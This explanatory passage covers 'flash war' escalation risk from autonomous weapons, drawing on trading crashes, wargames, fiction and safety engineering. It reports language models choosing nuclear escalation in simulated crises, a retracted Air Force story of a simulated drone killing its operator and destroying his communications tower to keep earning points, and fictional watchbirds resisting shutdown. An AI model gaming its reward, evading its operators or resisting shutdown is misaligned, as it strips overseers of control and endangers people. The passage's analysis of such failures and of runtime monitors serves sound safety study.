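| Next few hours | B considers attacking the base that A's drones use | Decide against it, unless that response is automatic too |

If an officer on A's side stopped A's drones 20 seconds after the first shot, the two countries would lose three drones between them instead of 30. B's drones would stop too, because they are only reacting, but the officer can't know that. If B had begun a real attack, A could lose its whole patrol by stopping. Even an officer who is quick enough to end the exchange may therefore let it continue.

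The exchange ends by itself after 50 seconds, because B has no drones left, and the two countries are not yet at war. War could follow if other automatic systems, such as missile batteries near the border, respond to the same events. It could also follow if B's leaders, who have just lost 20 drones and don't know why, decide to attack because of a machine's mistake.

The risk of escalation is greater if people are nearby. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Leys, 2020) quotes Scharre's warning that even a robot that shoots only in self-defence could fire when people wished it hadn't, and that any deaths could make the crisis hard to calm. Leys also describes a "Battle of New Orleans" problem, in which drones that keep radio silence could miss an order to stop. The name refers to a battle that British and American armies fought in 1815 because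 they had not yet heard that negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

### How far does the comparison with markets go?

The flash crash of 2010 is a poor guide to how a flash war would end. Exchanges could pause futures trading and later cancel trades because they had authority over all the traders. Altmann and Sauer point out that international politics has no such authority. Nobody can make both armies pause or undo a missile strike after it lands.

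In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose treaties that would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker. The breaker would be tied to a measure of escalation, such as the growth in combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too fast, automated weapons on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks, while sensors kept working. They acknowledge that an aggressor might take what it wanted without triggering the pause, and accept that defenders might suffer some short-term defeats.

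Trust looks like a harder problem. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state would let others inspect its weapons' software, and note that a state could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. A country that suspected its rival of doing this would have good reason to disable its own circuit breaker. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests a more modest agreement, modelled on Cold War rules for encounters between warships. Rivals would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, which would reduce some of the secrecy, but the agreement would not require them to stop firing.

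In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs are connected all day and their orders arrive almost instantly, but most weapons are usually out of range of enemy weapons. Trading firms also make money by trading, whereas governments in a crisis often want to avoid a fight.

### Wargames with human players

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. This gives countries a reason besides speed to hand over control, because a threat may be more convincing if the person making it can no longer easily withdraw it.

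The researchers also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that the other side wants to de-escalate. Their report is exploratory, and the weapons in the game behaved as people imagined such weapons would. A game like this can reveal a path to unintended escalation that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that path is.

A later tabletop game, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, dealt with chance encounters between American and Chinese drones and uncrewed ships. According to Breaking Defense, the expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for these craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. This fits the feedback rule, since one side's restraint slows an exchange whatever the other side does, though it may not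 stop it.

### Wargames with language models

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models, which lets them run far more games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each play an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, ran each of three scenarios ten times, and scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

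In every scenario, each model's average score was higher at the end than at the start, though most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 to 26 even in a scenario that began without any attack. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about seven percent of its actions. All these models are now long out of date.

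In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried two simple changes. One was to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The other was to add a short instruction to the prompt.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
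| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48 percent |
| Instruction to think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28 percent |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57 percent |

With the de-escalation instruction, escalation still increased over the 14 days, but the nations never used nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, which goes too far for a result from one small model. They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. A commander who found the calmer advice less useful might remove the instruction.

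Newer models did not behave more cautiously in the crisis games that Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Depending on the model, they used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 percent of their games. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. (The deadlines came with different scenarios, so other details may have contributed.)

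Payne's simulation also occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks were accidents. These accidents resemble the sun glint in the border example, because the opponent sees an attack and can't tell that it was an error. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme step both times, and the accident turned it into an all-out attack.

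Models look much less aggressive when researchers ask them single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, and no model chose to use them in more than about two percent. The answers were also unstable. When researchers asked each escalation question five times with the options shuffled, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions.

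Differences between the games probably explain much of the gap between two percent and 64 percent or more. Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns, and every game had a winner. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which two nuclear-armed rivals kept finding ways to avoid war, even after one of them, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The rivals fought a nuclear war only after League and Dawson told Red to settle a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they don't claim to know whether escalation comes from the models or from the goals that people give them.

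### What do these games show about weapons?

None of the language-model studies tests a flash war. In Rivera and colleagues' game, each turn represents a day, and the models write out their reasoning before they act. A drone returns fire without any assessment of its country's reputation or the value of the territory below. A prompt instruction about de-escalation would not stop the drone's sensor from mistaking sunlight for a launch.

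The studies are more relevant to the minutes and hours after the drones have fought, when leaders might ask a model what to do. A model that never suggests a concession, or whose advice changes each time someone asks, could help turn a brief clash between machines into a war. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that users may be able to make the advice calmer with almost no effort. League and Dawson's game suggests that an ordinary military goal, such as winning the dispute, could have the opposite effect.

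A military can partly test how its drones would interact with an enemy's, although secrecy prevents it from running both sides' actual software against each other. It can run its own software on both sides, or against many guesses about the enemy's. If small incidents often escalated in these tests, the military would know that its own rules for returning fire were dangerous. Good results against guesses would not prove that the real encounter was safe.

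### Would militaries give up control?

Critics doubt that militaries would hand over so much control. Commanders want weapons that follow orders, and a weapon that fires at the wrong moment may hit their own side. Horowitz notes in his 2026 article that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities. The Belfer Center expects senior American officials to limit the use of autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation. It also judged that the fully autonomous weapons people envision for Taiwan's defence were at least five years away.

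The main reply is that no military wants to be slower than its enemy. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only in areas where things happen faster than people can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he said the country might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate such decisions to machines. Scharre describes the same pressure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying militaries "have to go faster to keep up."

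Suppose drones from two opposing countries meet, and the first to fire survives. One fires half a second after it detects the other, while the other needs five seconds to get a person's approval. The drone that needs approval will lose almost every time. Both countries might prefer a world in which all drones wait for approval, but neither gains by being the only one to wait. The pressure to skip approval is weaker if drones are cheap and losing one makes little difference. Speed is also a risk for the side that adopts it, because fighting at machine speed can mean losing faster as well as winning faster, as Horowitz says in NTI's *Risky Business*.

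Leys cites Scharre's argument that countries normally reluctant to use autonomous weapons may deploy them in a crisis to keep their soldiers out of danger. Rival systems would then operate against each other for the first time when both governments already expected an attack.

Automation can also make restraint easier. A drone carries no crew, so a country can program it to take the first hit without firing back. If B's drones had needed approval to return fire and B's officers had held back, the border exchange would have ended with one lost drone. Leys thinks that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons could help prevent unintended escalation. But such rules are risky when countries compete for speed, because the side that absorbs the first shot may lose more than one drone if the attack is real.

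### Does losing a machine lead to war?

Governments may tolerate the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of people. The RAND researchers' conclusion that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones fits this idea, since an attack on a crewed ship risks killing its sailors. In January 2020, after the United States had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq. The attack killed nobody, and the United States did not respond in kind. The lack of deaths may partly explain this restraint, though Leys thinks that public doubts about whether killing Soleimani was legal also played some part.

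But leaders may also take more risks when they have only machines to lose. Altmann and Sauer write that wargames have confirmed this for existing uncrewed systems. Nobody has good estimates of how much drones change the number of clashes or the chance that each one leads to war, but if they tripled the first and halved the second, the overall risk would still rise by half.

### How much time do the weapons leave?

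A conflict can't escalate faster than its weapons travel, however fast the software is. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second crosses five kilometres in five seconds, but a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second needs more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres. A country with an hour's warning gains little by responding in a millisecond, as long as its own weapons will survive the attack.

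The flash war argument is therefore weakest for long-range nuclear strikes, where leaders usually have at least some minutes and strong reasons to wait for more evidence. Altmann and Sauer also accept that their mechanism would not work if only one side had autonomous weapons. But a fast clash could still make a slower crisis worse. Altmann and Sauer warn that swarms could attack the sensors and antennas that nuclear forces depend on. Leaders would then have as much time as before but less evidence, and they might mistake the damage for the start of a nuclear attack.

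The argument is strongest where both sides' machines meet at short range, especially when drones fight drones. It is also strong for cyber operations, which already move at machine speed, according to Rodriguez's summary of the Scharre interview. Distance gives defenders almost no extra time against a cyberattack. An automatic counterattack could also hit the wrong country, because attackers often work through other people's computers. But governments would still have to decide whether to respond to a cyberattack with missiles, and they could take days to do so.

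There is no confirmed case of automated forces starting or widening a war by reacting to each other. This is only weak evidence that it won't happen, because few rival forces are known to have faced each other with weapons that fire without approval. Outsiders might also fail to recognise a case, since they would need both sides' records to tell an automatic response from one an officer ordered.

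## What do novels and films show, and where do they mislead?

No flash war has been confirmed, so people often picture one by starting from a novel or a film. Stories about unstoppable machines are much older than automated weapons, and the source of the harm varies from story to story. In several of the best, nobody intends any harm, so they are a better guide to real accidents than *The Terminator*.

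### A broom, a wish and a fleet of metal birds

Wiener illustrated his argument about speed with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy orders a broom to carry water while his master is away and can't make it stop. Wiener added that the boy might have drowned before he found the right spell in his master's library. In Goethe's version of 1797, the boy chops the broom in two and both halves go on carrying water. Knight Capital's staff made a similar mistake in 2012, when their attempted repair spread the fault to the other servers. The fable has an easier ending because the master comes home and knows the spell, while nobody at Knight knew how to stop the fault.

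In Wiener's other example, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a magic paw to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from his son's factory tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company will pay £200. Wiener argued that magic in such tales grants wishes literally, and that a machine may likewise do something that only resembles what its owners wanted. The Patriot computer did this in 2003, when it classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile because its criteria were too broad for Iraq. The story misleads by making the literal result seem deliberately cruel. A computer has no cruel intent, and a badly written rule may go unfixed because it does no harm for years.

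In Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953), a large fleet of flying machines patrols American cities with a literal instruction to stop murder, and shocks anyone who is about to commit it. Some killers show none of the usual bodily signs, so without learning, the watchbirds would stop only about 70 percent of murders. They learn new definitions of murder, and each one sends what it learns to all the others.

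In Robert Sheckley's story "Watchbird", flying machines built to prevent murder cut violent crime by three-quarters. Then one knocks out a slaughterhouse worker, because killing an animal fits its definition of murder. The watchbirds later protect fish, flies and crops, and a patient dies because one stops the surgeon from operating. The manufacturers can switch the machines off only when they come in for weekly repairs. One company switches off about a quarter of its watchbirds before the rest classify this as murder and stop coming in.

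CrowdStrike's faulty file also reached a whole fleet before anyone understood the problem. But CrowdStrike sent the file from one place and could withdraw it after 78 minutes, whereas the watchbirds update one another with no central control. Sheckley left out nearly every safeguard an engineer might have added, so readers can easily see what each one is for, but they learn little about how a fleet with some of them would behave.

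The government's remedy is the Hawk, a faster, armoured machine that hunts watchbirds. Its makers reject remote control as too slow, and in their hurry they leave out the circuits that would limit its targets. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers that there are other living things to kill. Militaries that automate because their enemies have face the same temptation to leave out limits that take time.

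### Four stories about nuclear war

In *Fail-Safe* (1962), a novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, American bombers fly to holding points while officers identify an unknown aircraft. The aircraft is harmless, but an equipment fault sends one group of bombers an order to attack, and Soviet jamming prevents a recall. Beyond a certain point, the crews must ignore voices on the radio, even the president's, because an enemy could imitate them, so they also ignore a real recall.

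Real American bombers also turned back unless they received a coded order to attack, so a broken radio was fairly safe and the danger was a false order. In the closest real case, a faulty chip in June 1980 produced false warnings rather than false orders, and people could check the warnings against the sensors. The novel's scenario is much less plausible because it requires a fault that imitates a valid order and jamming at the same moment.

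In *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged general deliberately starts the war by sending his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The automated part is the Soviet "Doomsday Machine", which will destroy life on Earth if a nuclear weapon explodes on Soviet soil. Nobody can switch it off. Almost all the surviving bombers obey a recall, but one has lost its radio, and its bomb sets off the machine.

The real Soviet retaliation system, Perimeter, resembles the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove* but was reportedly less automatic. The film jokes that the Soviets built a deterrent without telling anyone. They kept Perimeter secret too, which is less absurd if its purpose was to reassure their own leaders.

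*WarGames* (1983) starts with a drill in which many officers fail to turn their launch keys, so the military gives the job to a computer. A teenager dials into it, thinks he has found a new game, and starts a simulated war that officers at NORAD mistake for a Soviet attack. Something similar had happened in November 1979, when test data appeared on NORAD's live screens. But NORAD assessed warnings and did not control the missiles, so a computer there could not have launched them.

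The ending of *WarGames* is also too comforting. The computer plays tic-tac-toe against itself, finds that neither side can win, and concludes the same about nuclear war. Wiener pointed out in 1960 that tic-tac-toe has a complete theory and war does not. He thought militaries might well train learning machines on war games because they would have no real nuclear wars to use. He warned that if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might secure "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the country's survival.

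In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a single missile of unknown origin heads for Chicago. According to Responsible Statecraft, the president and his team have 19 minutes to decide how to respond, and American interceptors fail with seven minutes left. In Time Out's *A House of Dynamite scared me to death* (2025), two nuclear policy experts call a window of about 18 minutes realistic. One concedes that this scenario may not be the most likely way for a nuclear war to start, but says nobody knows what is.

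The Modern War Institute at West Point calls the film "gripping cinema—and terrible nuclear strategy." One reason to agree is that the deadline is largely artificial. One warhead could not destroy America's missile submarines, so the president could wait until after the impact and find out who had fired. Experts also dismiss the lone surprise missile as fiction, according to IBTimes UK's *Is Netflix's 'A House of Dynamite' Real?*

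The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency objected to a different detail, a character's statement that the interceptors have a 50 percent chance of success. TheWrap's *Pentagon Insists 'A House of Dynamite' Nuclear Attack Is 'Vastly Different'* quotes an internal memo in which the agency claims 100 percent accuracy in tests "for more than a decade." But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* counts only three tests in the last decade and 20 in 25 years, and about half of those 20 failed under simplified conditions. A system that hits 55 percent of the time would succeed in three straight tests about one time in six, so the agency's perfect run is weak evidence that the system has improved.

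*A House of Dynamite* is less accurate about the number of interceptors. It shows two, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *What 'A House of Dynamite' Gets Right and Wrong About Missile Defense* (2025) says the military would probably fire more. If each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of hitting and they failed independently, two would both miss about 20 percent of the time, and four would all miss about 4 percent. The extra interceptors would help less if they shared a design flaw.

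### Why *The Terminator* hides accidents

In *The Terminator* (1984), a military AI system called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. People who expect danger to look like this will check machines for hostility and miss harmful systems that have none, such as Knight Capital's order router.

Sheckley's characters assume, mistakenly, that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous. When a manufacturer says he is uneasy about the watchbirds' learning circuits, his chief engineer teases him for fearing that machines will wake up and decide to rule the world. The engineer says there is no chance of that because they have no consciousness. He is right that they aren't conscious, but they kill people anyway.

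The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that stories about hostile AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That may explain their appeal, but they also draw attention away from the people around the machine, whom Skynet's story leaves out once the machine turns hostile. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that "at some level a human is always involved" and that automation changes where that involvement occurs. In real accidents, the people involved include the programmer who reused an old flag and the staff who never loaded an IFF code.

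*The Terminator* is still right that a machine can resist being switched off, though it doesn't have to hate anyone to do so. The watchbirds resist because their definition of life happens to include themselves.

### From a film to a presidential directive

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* on June 4, 1983. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms control, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan "the problem is much worse than you think."

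Fifteen months after Reagan asked about the teenager's break-in, the White House issued a directive on computer security, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It describes government systems as highly susceptible to interception and unauthorised access, and puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of setting security standards. It responds to Reagan's question about intruders but does not address computers that launch missiles.

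The break-in shown in *WarGames* was realistic because the screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had helped design NORAD's software. The screenwriters doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by phone, but Ware told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. He had warned about the risks of networked computers in 1967, so the film alerted the president to a problem that specialists had known about for 16 years.

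New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* ranks the film among the best examples of science fiction influencing policy. The sequence of events supports that, but the directive also replaced and extended an earlier policy on protecting government communications, so some version might have come anyway. The directive's influence soon faded. Members of Congress objected to giving a spy agency so much power over American computers, and Kaplan writes that the issue disappeared from high-level politics for about 12 years.

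Campaigners against autonomous weapons used the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) to try to influence policy. In it, terrorists get hold of tiny military drones that fly up to people's heads and explode. Scharre objected, in an article excerpted by CNAS (2017), that the polished production "helps to gloss over its leaps of logic." After the film's defenders answered him point by point, he wrote in CNAS (2018) that people can agree on what is technically feasible and still disagree about how institutions will react to it.

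A film such as *Slaughterbots* can make a small armed drone look convincing, but its prediction of mass killings also depends on whether militaries would build such drones in large numbers and how well they would guard them. The killings in the film are deliberate. It is about scale, since one person can launch many drones, but better supervision would not prevent harm that the person in charge intends.

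### Do films make people fear autonomous weapons?

The Estonian research centre ICDS (2018) quotes a passage from Scharre's book in which he wonders whether people would fear these weapons at all without the *Terminator* films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested part of this idea in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018) and summarised the results in Good Authority.

In a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, half said which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, then gave their views on autonomous weapons. The other half gave their views first. Neither this reminder of science fiction nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. Few people mentioned films when they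 explained their views in their own words.

These results are evidence against the claim that campaigners frighten the public with a label. Carpenter had found the same in an earlier survey. The results are less informative about Scharre's question, because a few questions about films can't undo decades of exposure, and the people who answered the weapons questions first had presumably heard of *The Terminator* too. With about 500 people in each half, the survey could also easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. The result for heavy viewers may partly reflect who chooses to watch science fiction, although that would not explain why the reminder affected them more.

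### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes refused permission to fire, which cost the drone points, so it killed the operator. After the trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

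The story spread quickly. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023) notes that the conference organisers published it under the heading "Is Skynet here already?" On June 2 they added a correction saying Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes a spokesperson for the Air Force saying the Air Force had run no such simulation.

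A careful reader could have doubted the story before the correction. If the drone needed permission for every strike, it is unclear how it attacked the operator without permission. The War Zone raised this problem and asked why the designers would have deducted points for hitting friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks altogether.

The story has some value as a thought experiment. It resembles "The Monkey's Paw", with a scoring rule in place of the wish, and it shows why designers should not reward a machine only for destroying targets. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible after correcting himself, but without a simulation, readers had only his opinion. A real simulation would have shown that at least one program had behaved this way under known conditions, and repeated runs could have shown how often.

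### Invented wars in AI research

Researchers also write scenarios, and usually label them clearly. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells several stories in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone. It presents them as possibilities, to answer people who hear warnings about extinction and ask how it could happen.

In one scenario, countries replace their soldiers with drone fleets programmed to attack at once if an enemy crosses a "red line". Leaders tighten these rules during negotiations to look tough. The automatic counterattacks go too far and cross the other side's red lines, until the exchange becomes a world war. Leaders who want to stop it worry about looking weak to their own public.

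This adds domestic politics to the flash war argument. In the earlier example of two drone patrols, an officer might hesitate to stop his drones because the attack could be real. Here a leader may know the escalation is a mistake and still not want to be the one who backs down.

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than a vague one even when it is less likely. The red-line story needs at least six things to happen: countries come to depend less on trade, drones replace soldiers, software takes over command, leaders program the red lines, the responses overshoot, and nobody reverses them in time. If each had a 70 percent chance once the previous ones had happened, all six would happen about 12 percent of the time. The overall danger could be higher, because a war could start in other ways. For example, countries that trade heavily could also program red lines.

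### From "could happen" to "how often"

A story can show how a safety rule might block a genuine recall, or lead a president to ask whether his computers are secure. It can't show how likely an event is, because the author decides what happens. The preface to *Fail-Safe* nevertheless claimed that the laws of probability made an accidental war certain in the end. Any possible event is certain to happen eventually if its chance is the same every year. The risk over a century depends on how large that chance is, which the novel doesn't help a reader estimate. At one percent a year, the chance of at least one accidental war in a century is 63 percent, but at one in a million a year it is 0.01 percent.

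Real accidents are better evidence than fiction because they prove that a mechanism can cause harm in practice. But people retell the famous ones because they were dramatic, so they are a poor guide to how often such harm occurs. Suppose automated systems develop 1,000 serious faults in a year, staff stop 990 of them within a minute, and the other ten make the news. Someone who knew only about those ten would think that people never stop a machine in time.

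Novels and films can also hide danger by leaving out some kinds of failure. Militaries keep some near misses secret, and a program that wrongly refuses benefits for years offers little drama for a film. Petrov's decision in 1983 shows that an officer can doubt a false alarm, but another officer might have believed it.

Estimating how often something goes wrong requires a count that includes the uneventful cases. Waymo's list of its cars' long stops during the San Francisco power cut includes them. It shows that roughly one car hindered emergency services for every 500 long stops, which nobody could have worked out from pictures of blocked streets.

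## Which technical limits keep fast systems within bounds?

Engineers can limit the damage from a fault without knowing what the fault will be. The loss formula multiplies the number of copies, the actions per minute, the share of actions that are wrong, the harm from each wrong action and the minutes to corrective action. Halving any one of these halves the loss, so it makes sense to start with whichever is easiest to cut. But every limit has a drawback, and most are automatic systems that can fail too.

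### Speed: order checks and trading halts

Software can limit what a machine does by checking each action before it takes effect. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted such a rule for stockbrokers, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Brokers with a direct connection to an exchange must block orders that would exceed a preset amount of credit or capital. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size, according to the legal news site Mondaq. JD Supra reports that the checks must be automatic and happen before the trade.

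The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router ran out of control in 2012, so it protects only firms that follow it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspections by the brokerage industry's own regulator, reports that some firms still lack reasonable limits, and that others left some order types out of their checks or set limits without considering how long a market needs to recover from a large order.

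A trading halt stops all firms, including those whose programs are working properly. In the flash crash of 2010, prices recovered after a five-second pause in futures trading. Regulators later introduced "price bands" for individual shares, which block trades too far from a reference price, usually the average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

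The bands worked badly on August 24, 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower after a sell-off in China. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. The figure of 1,278 halts probably covers all securities, because Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in funds, about 85 percent of the day's total.

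The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds. Trading paused in 90 of them, more than once in 74 and 11 times in one. Three of the funds tracked the same index, the S&P 500. In two of them, the gap between buying and selling prices widened to about six times its usual size. Trading in the third paused twice, and between the pauses its gap reached more than 250 times the usual size. The pauses may have driven buyers away, or a shortage of buyers may have caused both the pauses and the gap.

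One cause of the halts was a flaw in the price bands. If a share had no opening trade, the system used the midpoint between the first bid and the first offer as the reference price. Suppose a share is worth $50, but the first bid is $30 and the first offer is $50. The midpoint is $40, so a 10 percent band allows trades only between $36 and $44 and blocks trades at $50. Most of the halts were in securities with no opening trade, according to the exchanges' analysis, which the SEC cites. The exchanges changed the rule in July 2016.

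### March 2020: four halts for the whole market

A separate set of halts covers the whole market. On the day of the flash crash, it took a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index to trigger one, and the index fell about 9 percent, so nothing happened. Since then, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 has stopped trading for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall stops it again, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. The first level operated four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

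| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0 percent |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6 percent |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2 percent |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8 percent |

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. It bases this on quoted prices, which were steadier after trading resumed. The group consisted of exchanges and trading firms, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts. The World Federation of Exchanges, also an industry body, found that selling pressure eased after the halts. Investment Executive reports that the same study found a wider gap between buying and selling prices afterwards, which made trading more expensive.

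A trading halt can also cause the selling it is meant to stop, because people who expect the market to close may rush to sell first. Economists call this the magnet effect. In October 1997, American stock trading stopped after prices fell only about 4.5 percent. When it resumed, prices reached the second trigger in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. Many in the industry thought that having two triggers so close together had added to the selling. In January 2016, China suspended its market-wide halts within days of introducing them.

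The Working Group sees no magnet effect in 2020, since prices kept falling after each halt but the decline never reached 13 percent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because traders had little time to rush to sell before most of the halts. Three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, one of them in the first second. The effect had much chance to appear only on March 18, when prices slid for two hours before the halt.

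The 2020 halts also depended on a conference call. The futures exchange did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff manually halted trading when they heard the announcement on the call, about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts traded during these delays.

### Copies: releasing an update in stages

In a staged release, a company installs new software on a few machines, watches them, and then continues or stops. Microsoft released a major Windows 10 update this way in October 2018, offering it first to people who asked for it, a week before automatic distribution was due to begin. Some of them lost documents because the update deleted old folders that its programmers had assumed were empty. Microsoft stopped the release within days and issued a corrected version in November.

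Microsoft said that about one installation in 10,000 had led to a report of lost files. At that rate, the roughly 700 million computers running Windows 10 would have produced about 70,000 reports. The staged release contained the fault, but Microsoft could have caught it sooner. Volunteers testing an early version had already reported missing files, and the company had overlooked their reports among thousands of others.

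The loss formula shows how much a company can gain from staging. Suppose it runs 10,000 machines that each perform one action a minute, and a bad update makes one action in 100 go wrong. Each wrong action costs $50. Staff notice the problem after 20 wrong actions and then need an hour to stop it.

| | All machines at once | 1 percent first |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with the update | 10,000 | 100 |
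| Wrong actions per minute | 100 | 1 |
| Time to notice | 12 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Time to stop it after that | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Wrong actions in total | 6,020 | 80 |
| Loss | $301,000 | $4,000 |

The loss falls to about a seventy-fifth of its original size, rather than a hundredth, because the fault takes longer to show up in a small group of machines. The first stage must also last longer than the 80 minutes. If the software went on to the other machines after half an hour, the company would still lose about $250,000, unless the release was set to pause automatically at the first sign of trouble.

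A small first stage can also miss a fault that affects few machines. If only one machine in 1,000 has the settings that trigger it, a group of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of including one. When security updates are staged, the machines that wait stay exposed to attack. That is a reason to keep the stages short, though CrowdStrike decided after its 2024 outage to stage its data files as well.

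The release system can itself fail. On April 11, 2016, Google tried a new network configuration at one site before sending it everywhere. The trial detected that the configuration was unsafe, but a bug kept this result from reaching the software that managed the release, so the release continued. Internet traffic to the servers Google rents to customers failed in every region for 18 minutes.

Using different designs for the same job also reduces the number of copies. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Synergistic Simplex* that using different algorithms or sensors makes shared failures less likely. It doesn't rule them out. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version a million times. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent faults would explain, apparently because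 some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. A company would also have to pay to build and maintain every version.

### Error share: a simple controller that can overrule a complex one

An independent check reduces the share of wrong actions that take effect. It is most useful for trained models and other programs too complex for anyone to test fully. In run-time assurance, engineers accept that they can't prove such a program safe, and check its commands while it runs.

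*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which a primary controller, which may be a person or a trained model, does the task while a monitor tracks how close the machine is to danger. At a set boundary, a simple backup controller replaces or changes the primary controller's command. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but they don't have to verify them again each time the primary controller changes.

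The boundary has to come well before the accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour: it hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller could save it. The backup must take over while its own manoeuvre will still work. For a car that brakes at a steady rate, the last safe moment is when

distance to obstacle = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate).

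A vehicle moving at 30 metres a second, with a half-second delay and braking of 8 metres a second squared, travels 15 metres during the delay and 56 while braking, so it needs about 71 metres to stop. The complex program can drive as designed until an obstacle is within that distance.

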